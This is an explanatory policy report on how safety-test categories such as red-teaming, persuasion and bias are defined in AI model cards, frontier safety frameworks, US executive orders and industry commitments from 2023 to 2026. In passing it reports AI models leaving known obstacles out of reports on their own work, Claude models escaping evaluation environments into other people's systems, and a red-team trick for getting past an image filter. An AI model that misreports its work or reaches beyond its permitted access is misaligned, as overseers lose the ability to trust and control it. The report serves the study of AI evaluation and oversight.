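# How safety evaluation categories are standardised in frontier AI documentation and procurement

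## The documents, and the kinds of test they name

Companies that build large AI models test them for dangerous or unwanted behaviour before release and publish reports on the results. Most of the attention goes to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, from developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Governments also ask for these reports in laws, voluntary agreements and software purchasing contracts. All these documents group tests under headings, or evaluation categories, such as "cybersecurity", "red-teaming" and "bias". The wording of a heading matters because a developer who has to report under it will do the work it describes and may well do no more.

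Most of the headings for safety evaluations appear in four kinds of document. One is the *card*, which developers write and publish. A model card is a short, structured description of a model, its intended uses and its test results. A system card is a long report that accompanies a major release and covers tests, safeguards and the decision to release. Anyone may read a card, but nobody outside the company can enforce what goes into it unless a law or contract applies.

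Developers also write *safety frameworks*, which are standing policies on which risks the company tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a threshold, meaning a stated level of capability or risk. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body, lists six frameworks, from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These are public, but each company's own management enforces its framework and can rewrite it.

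*Voluntary commitments* are public texts that a government and a group of companies agree on and the companies sign. A company that breaks its commitments risks embarrassment, not a fine. *Procurement templates* are the questionnaires and standard clauses that a buying office gives to vendors. Often only the buyer sees the answers, but it can reject the bid or end the contract if a vendor falls short.

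### From the model card to the system card

The model card began as a proposal from a group of researchers, most of them at Google. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) recommended that every released model come with a one- to two-page record. (The paper is usually cited as 2019 because they presented it at a conference in January of that year.) Their template has nine headings: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations.

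"Model Cards for Model Reporting" responded to the discovery that commercial systems for face recognition, criminal justice and comment moderation worked worse for some groups of people than for others, which users had learned only after release. The main part of a model card is therefore a table of results broken down by group. The paper includes two example cards. One describes a classifier that detects smiles in photographs, and the breakdown shows that when it labelled someone as smiling, it was wrong far more often for older men than for any other group. The other describes a tool that scores comments for toxicity, whose first version performed badly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian".

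The model card has no separate heading for safety tests in the present sense. The closest match is the "risks and harms" prompt under ethical considerations, where developers should try to identify who might be harmed, how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. Developers who cannot determine this may note that the risks "were considered but remain unknown". The paper mentions adversarial testing and outside audits as separate tools that could complement the card. This was reasonable enough for a smile detector, which did not need testing for dangerous capabilities such as helping someone make a nerve agent.

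*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) identified the same gap after general-purpose models had arrived. The 2019 template has no dedicated structure for safety evaluations and risk assessments. The *EvalCards* template has one field for safety tests and another for third-party risk assessments. In the paper's completed card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, both fields are marked "N.A." Dedicated fields make missing tests visible but don't ensure that anyone runs them.

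Mitchell and her co-authors thought it unlikely, at least in the near term, that anyone could standardise or formalise model cards enough to prevent misleading claims. They wrote that a card's usefulness depends on the integrity of whoever fills it in.

The system card came from a different complaint, that a card about a single model gives a poor picture of the system that uses it. In February 2022 Meta published a prototype for the ranking of posts in the Instagram feed, and explained it in *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022). A product usually contains several models, and the same model can do different jobs. An image classifier might help remove harmful content in one system and choose which posts to recommend in another. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) credits Meta with the argument that risk lies in the whole system of data, model and product, but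 the 2022 article focuses more on helping ordinary users understand why they saw particular content.

OpenAI kept the name "system card" but used it for a different kind of document. Its *GPTV System Card*, which covers the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, cites as precedents the 2019 model card paper, Meta's post, and OpenAI's own 2022 document on the risks and limitations of its image generator DALL·E 2. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* of March 2023 set the pattern for language models. In it, OpenAI listed twelve areas of risk, including hallucination (confident falsehood), privacy, weapons, cybersecurity and economic impacts, and warned in a footnote that the areas overlap and are not an ideal taxonomy. OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts to probe the model, and compared an early version, with few protections, against the version it meant to launch. It also had the Alignment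 Research Center, a non-profit research group, test whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help. The conclusion was that it probably could not yet.

The cards have since grown much longer. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reported that the model's card ran to 244 pages. The cards also have more headings, which name different kinds of things. The table of contents of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (7 October 2026) lists "Health", which is a subject; "HealthBench", a set of test questions on that subject; "Jailbreaks", a form of attack; and "Respecting Warnings", a way for a model to behave.

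### The methods of testing

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* is the most useful attempt to classify these tests. It groups them by objective and by method, of which there are three.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions or tasks with standard scoring, so anyone can repeat it and compare models. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, for instance, consists of questions on knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security that might interest a malicious actor.

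*Red-teaming* is structured adversarial testing meant to find flaws. The Forum's definition borrows its wording from a 2023 US executive order. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that testers could get round filters on gore by asking for "red liquid" instead of blood. A benchmark would catch that trick only if its designers had already thought of it. In the GPT-4 card, OpenAI acknowledged that it was also using "red team" for stress tests and boundary tests, and that it was looking for clearer terms, partly to avoid giving false assurance.

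A *controlled trial* tests people. In the Forum's example, one group uses a frontier model and another uses only web search, and both attempt steps of a protocol for synthesising a pathogen. The difference between the groups' results estimates how much the model helps beyond web search.

The taxonomy's other line, the objective, also has three entries. A *maximal capability evaluation* looks for the most a model can do, usually after its developer has trained it to follow instructions but before it has protections. Testers may retrain the model, give it tools and try any prompt, as long as a realistic attacker could do the same. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes a test that comes close to this, in which testers told a variant with reduced safety training to plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. A *safeguard evaluation* measures how well the protections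 hold. OpenAI found that the image-reading GPT-4 refused 97.2% of requests for illicit advice in an internal test. A model can score alarmingly on capability and reassuringly on refusals, so neither result can substitute for the other.

The remaining objective is *uplift*, meaning how much more harm a person can do with the model than without it. It fits the scheme a little awkwardly, since an uplift study is more or less a controlled trial, and the Forum's own comparison table covers only maximal capability and safeguard evaluations. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues that evaluations should nevertheless measure uplift, because a model that produces dangerous text may add nothing to what a search engine offers. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word presupposes an improvement and research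 communities use it differently. In AI safety it mostly refers to added capacity for harm, while researchers on human performance use it for any measurable gain.

Readers can also easily mistake participants' own judgments of how much a model helped them for an uplift result. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, quotes an exercise in which Anthropic had teams work on biology problems with its model Claude Mythos 5.2. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. A controlled trial would instead measure how people perform without it.

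Two kinds of test that now appear in system cards are missing from the taxonomy. One is the *alignment assessment*, which tests what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. For example, OpenAI's recent card for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that both models were more likely than their predecessor to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their own work. The other is the *interpretability evaluation*, in which researchers examine a model's internal activity as well as its outputs, as Anthropic has done for several of its system cards. The Forum presents its objectives as examples, not a complete list, so the omission doesn't imply a judgment of either kind of test. But a reporting form based on the taxonomy would have no category for them.

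The Forum's 2025 technical report is narrower and more practical. It deals only with capability, and it leaves aside new safeguards, alignment and testing by third parties. Interpretability appears there as future work that may improve assessments. Instead of sorting tests by technique, the Frontier Model Forum sorts them by the argument they support, and biology again provides the illustrations:

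- A *relative capability assessment* compares a new model with an older one. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than a model the developer has already judged safe, the developer infers that it is no more dangerous.
- A *bottleneck assessment* starts from what stops attackers now. If experts believe that novices fail for want of laboratory skill, the test is whether the model can supply that skill.
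- A *threat simulation assessment* has novices carry out a harmless imitation of a whole sequence of steps, with and without the model.

Developers can finish the comparison with an older model within days. A bottleneck assessment takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, and a threat simulation takes so many resources that the Forum doubts it is feasible for every model. All three count as "assessing biological capability", but the comparison, which is the quickest, also has the weakest link to real harm. The Forum acknowledges that developers run and score benchmarks inconsistently and that researchers seldom check whether a benchmark measures what it is supposed to.

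### Risks are not methods, and interpretability is not explainability

A *risk category* is the harm a test is about, such as cyber offence or help with biological weapons. An *evaluation method* is how someone runs the test. The two vary independently. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI's red-teamers looked at weapons and disinformation, while its automated evaluations covered demographic bias, racy images and pictures of public figures.

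The safety frameworks mostly specify a risk but leave the test method open. A typical threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training to create and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. According to the Frontier Model Forum, each developer selects the method it finds most appropriate. In a separate brief on biology, the Forum tabulated the tests for biological risk reported in published documents. OpenAI used red-teaming for GPT-4, Google DeepMind used benchmarks for Gemini 1.5 Pro, Meta used a controlled study for Llama 3, and Anthropic combined benchmarks with a controlled study for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All four could truthfully report that they had tested for biological risk, but readers could not compare their results.

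By contrast, Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act specifies a method. As Dhar and colleagues describe it, the article requires model evaluations and adversarial testing for general-purpose models with systemic risk. The phrase "adversarial testing" does not by itself tell a developer whether to test for weapons advice, hacking or manipulation, so other texts have to specify that. A checklist can have the same defect on a smaller scale. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) offers a template for models that anyone can download. The template has a yes-or-no entry for whether the developer used red-team feedback in training, but a "yes" does not show what the red team was looking for.

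Interpretability and explainability need separating for a similar reason. Interpretability research looks inside the model. Explainability, as buyers and regulators use the word, is the ability to tell a user or a citizen why a system gave a particular result. In the 2019 paper, Mitchell and colleagues listed the two separately among optional additions to a card: interpretability techniques such as saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected a classification, and explanations suited to particular audiences. When Meta spoke of making AI "more explainable", it meant plain-language accounts for Instagram users. But *Eval Factsheets* (2025), a proposed template for documenting evaluations, defines interpretability as the "understandability and explainability" of a model's decisions and internal representations, so it treats explainability as part of interpretability.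 The difference matters in a contract because a vendor can satisfy a demand for explainability with a well-written page of text and never examine the model's internals. Even months of laboratory research on those internals may not produce an explanation for a person whose benefit claim a system has rejected.

### Four questions

The distinctions so far reduce to four questions that one can put to any card, framework, commitment or contract.

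1. **What is named?** It may be a risk, a method, or both.
2. **What counts as doing it?** A definition may be strict enough to exclude a token effort, or it may accept a two-day benchmark run and a months-long trial alike.
3. **Who must do it, and who sees the result?** The tester may be the developer, a contractor or a government institute, and the reader may be the public, a regulator or a single purchasing officer.
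4. **What follows from a bad result?** A document may require a delay, new safeguards or a notice to someone, or nothing at all.

The GPT-4 card names its twelve areas clearly but is less precise about what counts as testing them, given OpenAI's own remarks about the term "red team". OpenAI chose the testers and acknowledged that they leaned towards highly educated people with ties to English-speaking Western countries, which probably affected what they looked for. The public saw the write-up, with examples that OpenAI described as cherry-picked to illustrate particular concerns. In response to the results, OpenAI trained the model to refuse more requests and added monitoring, but it had not yet published a safety framework that set out in advance what decision a given result would lead to.

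OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and its "High" threshold for biological and chemical capabilities. It applied what it called its strongest safeguards yet and released the model. So a threshold can work as written without preventing a release. The Frontier Model Forum observes that frameworks differ on this point. Some prescribe particular safeguards once a model reaches a capability, while others call for another assessment of the risk that remains after safeguards. The Forum's report gives no detailed guidance on how to decide when a capability has become worrying enough to require either, and leaves the matter to future work.

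## Red-teaming in voluntary commitments and government definitions, 2023 to 2026

Red-teaming was the first kind of safety test that the US government persuaded AI companies to promise in public. On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The first of the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) is "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems", covering misuse, societal risks and national security. Most of the companies already red-teamed their systems in-house, but KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems* reported that all seven had now also agreed to let outside experts test them before release.

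The companies undertook to give "significant attention" to five areas:

- help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons, for instance by making them easier for newcomers to develop;
- cyber capabilities, meaning help with finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, with the caveat that defenders can use the same skills;
- the effects of tool use and of interaction between systems, including control of physical equipment;
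- a model's capacity to copy itself;
- societal risks, such as bias and discrimination.

Bias fits badly in this list because discrimination is mostly a matter of how often a system fails one group compared with another. Red-teamers can find examples of bias, but they can't easily establish a rate, and a single biased answer shows much less than a single case of a model copying itself. The original model card measured these differences with a table of results by group.

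The commitments do not define red-teaming. The companies promised a "multi-faceted, specialized, and detailed" regime that draws on independent experts, but they could meet that description with very different amounts of work. The text describes evaluation as an open scientific problem. The same commitment mentions interpretability, but only as a subject for research.

The scope of the commitments is also ambiguous. They apply only to generative models more powerful overall than the "current industry frontier", which the text illustrates with GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2. If "current" means July 2023, the commitments cover nearly every large model released since, but if the frontier moves, they cover only a model more powerful than all others on the market. For the second group of companies, which signed in September, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) instead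 compared new models with the most advanced model the same company had produced. This settled whose frontier counted, although a company could still exclude a new model that was weaker than its own best.

Much of the later argument about system cards began with the sixth commitment. Companies agreed to publish a report for every significant new public release within scope, covering the safety evaluations they had run, the effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. They need to describe tests of dangerous capabilities only as far as they can responsibly disclose them. This exception is sensible, but each company decides for itself how to apply it. The commitment sets no deadline or format for these reports.

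The companies also did not agree to any penalty for breaking the commitments. The Associated Press's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. White House officials presented the commitments as an interim measure before regulation, and the companies intended to keep to them until rules on substantially the same issues took effect.

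### The definition in Executive Order 14110

Three months later, President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defined red-teaming as a "structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities" in AI systems, in which testers often work under controlled conditions and with the developer. The order adds that dedicated teams usually do this work, using adversarial methods to look for "harmful or discriminatory outputs", unexpected behaviour, limitations and opportunities for misuse.

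In computer security, a red team imitates an attacker trying to break into an organisation. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy pointed out in *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order* that the executive order's definition of red-teaming is broader and does not necessarily require adversarial attacks. On that reading, methodically asking an AI system ordinary questions and recording its mistakes could count as red-teaming.

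The order also required companies developing "dual-use foundation models" to report the results of red-team tests, among other information, to the federal government. A dual-use foundation model had at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and performed well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's three examples were making it much easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model still met the definition if its developer had added safeguards, so developers could not avoid reporting by training a model to refuse.

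The order's account of red-teaming mentions discriminatory outputs, so a developer could describe testing for bias as red-teaming. But discrimination was not among those three examples of what made a model reportable.

The law firm Covington warned in *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) that it was unclear how the government would decide which models qualified. A chart of the order's tasks by another law firm, Brownstein, lists a 90-day deadline for the Commerce Department to impose the reporting duty. The chart also lists red-teaming guidelines as work still to do. The order allowed 270 days for those guidelines, so companies had to report their tests before officials had explained how to run them.

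President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Klare (2026) reports in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* that he soon signed another, which told senior officials to end his predecessor's measures for regulating advanced models. The federal reporting duty lapsed, but the definition is still quoted in the Frontier Model Forum's taxonomy of evaluations, an industry paper that predates the revocation. The paper gives the wrong number for the revoked order (14410).

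The Forum's version differs slightly from the order's. It refers to "an AI model or system" rather than only "an AI system", so it plainly covers tests of a model with no product built around it. It also stops after the first sentence, perhaps only to keep the quotation short, and so leaves out discriminatory outputs. The Forum adds that red-teaming usually differs from capability evaluation in how closely testers simulate a particular attacker, which restores the adversarial element that the order had made optional. Red-teaming has kept some official standing elsewhere, in federal purchasing rules and, as "adversarial testing", in EU law.

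### Thresholds at Seoul

In May 2024, before the revocation, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They included all seven of the original White House signatories, as well as Samsung, the French company Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu. The text still mentions red-teaming for "severe and novel threats", but only in a list of existing good practices. The main obligations concern risk thresholds. Each company commits to publishing a safety framework, setting the threshold at which it would consider a severe risk intolerable unless mitigated, and explaining what it will do if a model reaches that threshold. It also commits not to develop or deploy a model at all if it cannot keep the risk below the threshold.

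Companies that signed the White House commitments in 2023 had to run red-team tests and report on them, but they had not promised to do anything in particular if the results were bad. The Seoul text adds such a promise, and red-teaming becomes one of several ways to find out whether a model has reached a threshold.

The Seoul commitments, however, drop the detailed list of risks. They cover "severe" risks, which the companies define with input from governments and others where appropriate. A framework that covers only biological weapons and hacking, and omits bias, is compatible with the text. The companies also promised public transparency, except where it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society.

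### The missing card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it described as its most intelligent model, without a model card. Critics pointed to the 2023 commitment to report on every significant public release and to the transparency terms agreed in Seoul. Google replied that the release was experimental, that it had already run safety tests and adversarial red-teaming internally, and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available.

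Google published a short model card about three weeks after the release and added detail later. In August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments. No government penalised Google, which replied that it was meeting the commitments and that its models went through rigorous checks, including by the UK's AI Security Institute.

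Google had a point about the wording, since neither text sets a date for the report or deals with experimental releases. But the 2023 commitment covers "public releases", and members of the public were using this model from the start. If calling a model "experimental" suspends the duty to report, a company can serve a very large number of people for weeks before any outsider reads the test results, and the company itself decides when to use the label. Google did publish the card well before general availability in June, which was sooner than it had said it would. Public criticism was probably part of the reason, and there is little else to enforce a voluntary commitment.

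Even a model card published on time might have given readers little detail about the testing. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) found no widely used standard for documenting tests of dangerous capabilities and little consistency in the detail that developers give. It proposed a standard, with a three-page template, under which a developer would report the exact version it tested, the safeguards active at the time, and how long it allowed for interpreting the results before deployment. The last item is directly relevant to a release like Gemini's. However, the first version of the standard covers only chemical and biological benchmarks and treats red-teaming as a separate method, so a company would have to adapt it to report red-teaming results consistently.

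### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The US AI Safety Institute, the government body best placed to supply common methods, was changing its priorities in the same months. The Biden administration had set it up in late 2023, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, to develop standards for testing AI models and authenticating AI-generated content. In March 2025 the institute's research partners received a revised cooperation agreement that no longer mentioned AI safety, responsible AI or fairness, and gave priority to reducing "ideological bias".

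In June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It would now focus on "demonstrable risks", and the department gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. It would also examine foreign models for back doors and covert influence. The department no longer listed the societal risks that had come last on the 2023 list.

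CAISI continued adversarial testing. That September, it tried to jailbreak models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and to hijack agents built on them. It also measured how often the models repeated Chinese government narratives, so it was still testing political content, at least in foreign models.

Companies made further commitments at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, but these had little to do with safety testing. They promised to share anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use AI, as evidence for policy on jobs and skills, and to strengthen evaluation across languages and cultural settings. The stated aim of the second commitment was for systems to work well for more of the world's people, which a developer can pursue without red-teaming. Multilingual tests can also be relevant to safety, because a model that refuses a harmful request in English may comply in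 a language with less training data. The declaration that governments adopted at the same summit stressed "industry-led voluntary measures". MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, contrasted this with the heavy focus on safety in the declaration from the first such summit, held in Britain in 2023.

### Internal controls and outside auditors

In June 2026 the Trump administration returned to frontier model testing with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*. The order focuses mainly on defending computer systems, but it also provides for a voluntary government review of advanced models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed it. The Congressional Research Service warned in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the review could leave gaps if major developers stayed out, if the criteria for covered models were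 too narrow, or if the time allowed was too short to find the risks. It also said participating companies might face more probing questions about their red-teaming results.

In early August, officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies to clear up confusion over how the arrangement would work. The White House kept the resulting rulebook private (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). On 9 September, advocacy organisations urged the president to publish it (ARI, 2026, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*). Under Biden's order, the public could read what companies had to report to the government, but not the reports themselves.

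Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The accord is public. It is two pages long and titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. Amazon and Microsoft, which signed the 2023 voluntary commitments, did not sign this one.

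The accord has four "layers of controls and audits". Each company is to monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment, and an independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the wording of all four layers, which does not include red-teaming. A company may well use red-teaming in its monitoring, but it has not promised to do so under the accord's four layers.

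Bias and other societal harms are missing too. The listed areas are cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and a newer concern, that models should not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* links that phrase to recent incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from an evaluation environment and got into other people's systems, and Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed testing incidents. The companies had treated testing as a protection against dangerous models in 2023, but by 2026 some of the danger came from the testing itself.

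The accord's main addition is an external auditor. Under the third layer, the auditor checks whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". The company decides what is intended, so an auditor could truthfully confirm that a weak filter works as designed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method.

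In January, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) had already proposed a more demanding role for auditors. They would verify a company's claims and judge its practices against outside standards, with access to non-public information and the freedom to choose their own measures. The paper defines four levels of assurance and places the best current practice at the lowest, where auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody can yet carry out an audit at either of the top two levels. The accord doesn't specify a level, so a company could comply with an audit near the bottom of this scale. The audit reports go to the board committee, and none of the four layers provides for publishing them.

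The agreement creates no new legal requirements, though Trump told reporters it was morally binding. In one of the first steps under it, the White House's AI task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle the technology. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force commissioned a study from the president's council of science advisers on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability".

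CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates set at a meeting between officials and the signatories on 3 December. The companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce how they would put the internal controls in place. They have until 31 January 2027 to adopt minimum standards for those controls, and they "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then. Auditors hired on schedule could therefore spend their first month without minimum standards to audit against.

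The table sets the five main texts side by side.

| Text | Tests it names | Risks it lists |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Internal and external red-teaming; public reports with safety evaluations and adversarial testing | Biological, chemical and radiological weapons; cyber; tool use; self-replication; bias and discrimination |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 (revoked January 2025) | AI red-teaming, with results reported to the government | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber; evasion of human control. Discriminatory outputs appear only in the definition of red-teaming |
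| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Risk assessments against thresholds; internal and external red-teaming | "Severe" risks, which each company specifies |
| New Delhi commitments, February 2026 | Evaluation across languages and cultural settings | None |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Internal monitoring; independent external assessment of controls | Cyber, biological and chemical threats; unintended access to technical systems |

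## Persuasion in OpenAI's frameworks and system cards

The White House commitments of July 2023 did not ask companies to test whether their models could talk people into things. OpenAI added that risk itself five months later. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), published on 18 December, was the company's first safety framework, and OpenAI described it as one way of meeting the July commitments. It had four "tracked risk categories":

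- cybersecurity;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, usually shortened to CBRN;
- persuasion;
- model autonomy, which included a model's ability to copy itself, adapt and do AI research.

OpenAI (2023) defined a model's persuasiveness by the kind of human persuasion it could replace. Strong persuasion, such as a one-to-one conversation with a campaigner or a highly polished podcast, is rare because it takes effort. A model could produce any amount of content up to its level of persuasiveness at almost no cost. OpenAI set four levels and tied each to a rule about release. These rules applied to the model's score after safeguards.

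| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI could do with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Persuade about as well as a low-quality article | Release it |
| Medium | Persuade about as well as typical human content, such as an op-ed from a reputable news source or a conversation with a randomly chosen person | Release it |
| High | Persuade about as well as a "country-wide change agent" | Develop it further, but not release it |
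| Critical | Convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest | Neither release it nor develop it further |

Researchers can test the lower half of this scale by comparing a model's articles with human ones. The upper half is much harder to test because they can't recruit country-wide change agents as a control group. OpenAI acknowledged that its thresholds from medium upwards were speculative in all four categories. It also put tests of deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up secrets or access) under persuasion, so the category covered more than political opinion.

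### The GPT-4o tests

OpenAI applied the scale to GPT-4o, which works with both text and speech. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI set the thresholds in advance and tested text and speech separately.

For text, researchers measured how far articles and chatbots generated by GPT-4o moved people's opinions on selected political topics, and compared the results with those of articles by professional writers. Overall the model was no more persuasive than the professionals, but it did better in three of twelve comparisons. OpenAI concluded that text "marginally" crossed from low into medium risk.

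For voice, the researchers measured changes in hypothetical party preferences. Some participants listened to an audio clip from GPT-4o or a human, and others had a conversation with one of them. The more than 3,800 participants all came from US states where three election forecasters agreed that the Senate race was not close, presumably so that the experiment could not affect a tight contest. The model's clips shifted opinion 78% as much as the human clips, and its conversations 65% as much as the human conversations. A week later, very little of either effect remained (0.8% for the model's conversations and −0.72% for its clips). OpenAI rated voice as low risk.

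The test was reasonably careful, with human baselines, a large sample and a follow-up. But its comparison with humans leaves out cost, the reason OpenAI had given for worrying about persuasion. A campaign may well prefer a million AI conversations with 65% of a human's effect, at almost no cost, to a few thousand conversations with human persuaders. The test also measured opinions, while the framework's critical level was about getting people to act.

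*When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) examines how these mixed results became a single public label. The card's scorecard rates GPT-4o "Medium" for persuasion, and readers see that rating before the details. Samadi argues that people will repeat the label more readily than the word "marginally". That is probably right, although OpenAI printed the qualification directly under the score. The rating did not affect the release because the framework allowed OpenAI to release models rated medium.

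### Version 2 drops the category

In February 2025, in an update for the AI summit in Paris, OpenAI (2025) announced that it was working on a revised framework, with refinements to its thresholds and safeguards. The new text came out on 15 April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2, limits the framework to "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI now tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria:

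1. **Plausible.** OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. **Measurable.** Tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. **Severe.** A plausible threat model leads to harm on the scale just described.
4. **Net new.** Nobody could have caused the outcome with the tools of about 2021, at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker.
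5. **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People feel the harm immediately, or nobody has a feasible way to repair it.

Three tracked categories remain: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which OpenAI separated from the old autonomy category. OpenAI also created a second tier of five "research categories" for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not meet the criteria for tracking. These are long-range autonomy, sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests), autonomous replication and adaptation, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological capabilities.

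Persuasion is in neither tier, but parts of the old category survive elsewhere. Deception now appears under undermining safeguards, and social engineering appears under long-range autonomy, as something a model might do during a cyberattack. OpenAI dropped the part about changing the public's beliefs.

Version 2 of OpenAI's framework includes none of the commitments for persuasion that it includes for tracked and research categories. Every model the framework covers goes through automated tests in the tracked categories before release. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from across the company, which can ask for deeper tests or recommend more safeguards. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, with oversight from a board committee, and OpenAI promises to publish capability results for each tracked category with major releases. For research categories,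 OpenAI promises to develop threat models and better tests, and to share summaries where feasible.

Version 2 also removed the low and medium levels, which OpenAI had found played no operational role in its work, and kept only high and critical. A model at the high level now needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release, and a model at the critical level also needs them during development. The scale would therefore no longer include GPT-4o's medium score for persuasion even if OpenAI had kept the category.

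### OpenAI's reasons and the objections

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three other ways the company handles persuasion: the Model Spec, its document on how its models should behave; a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying; and investigations of misuse, including influence operations, which are covert attempts to steer public opinion. In the framework itself, OpenAI argued that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It pointed to its work with C2PA, an industry body that develops ways to record where content came from, and to its support for state bills on the same subject.

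None of these safeguards is a capability evaluation, though some are useful. A provenance record, for example, can help a voter find out that a video is synthetic, but it doesn't measure how persuasive a chatbot is when the voter knows it is a chatbot.

OpenAI's other reason was that persuasion does not fit the criteria, but it did not explain which ones. It would be hard for OpenAI to claim that persuasion cannot be measured, because it had run an experiment on thousands of people the year before, although that experiment covered only the lower levels. Persuasion also seems to pass the "net new" test. Propaganda is very old, but the test counts a new scale or a new cost, and OpenAI's original concern was low cost. Severity and immediacy are more plausible grounds. A manipulated election is a serious harm that may kill nobody and have no obvious financial cost, and people who have been misled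 can sometimes change their minds. But propaganda that helped to start a war would easily meet the definition of severe harm.

The criteria also can't explain why persuasion did not become a research category, since OpenAI created the research tier for capabilities that don't meet them. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to that tier partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It therefore kept a risk in the framework that it could not properly test, but dropped persuasion, which it had already tested.

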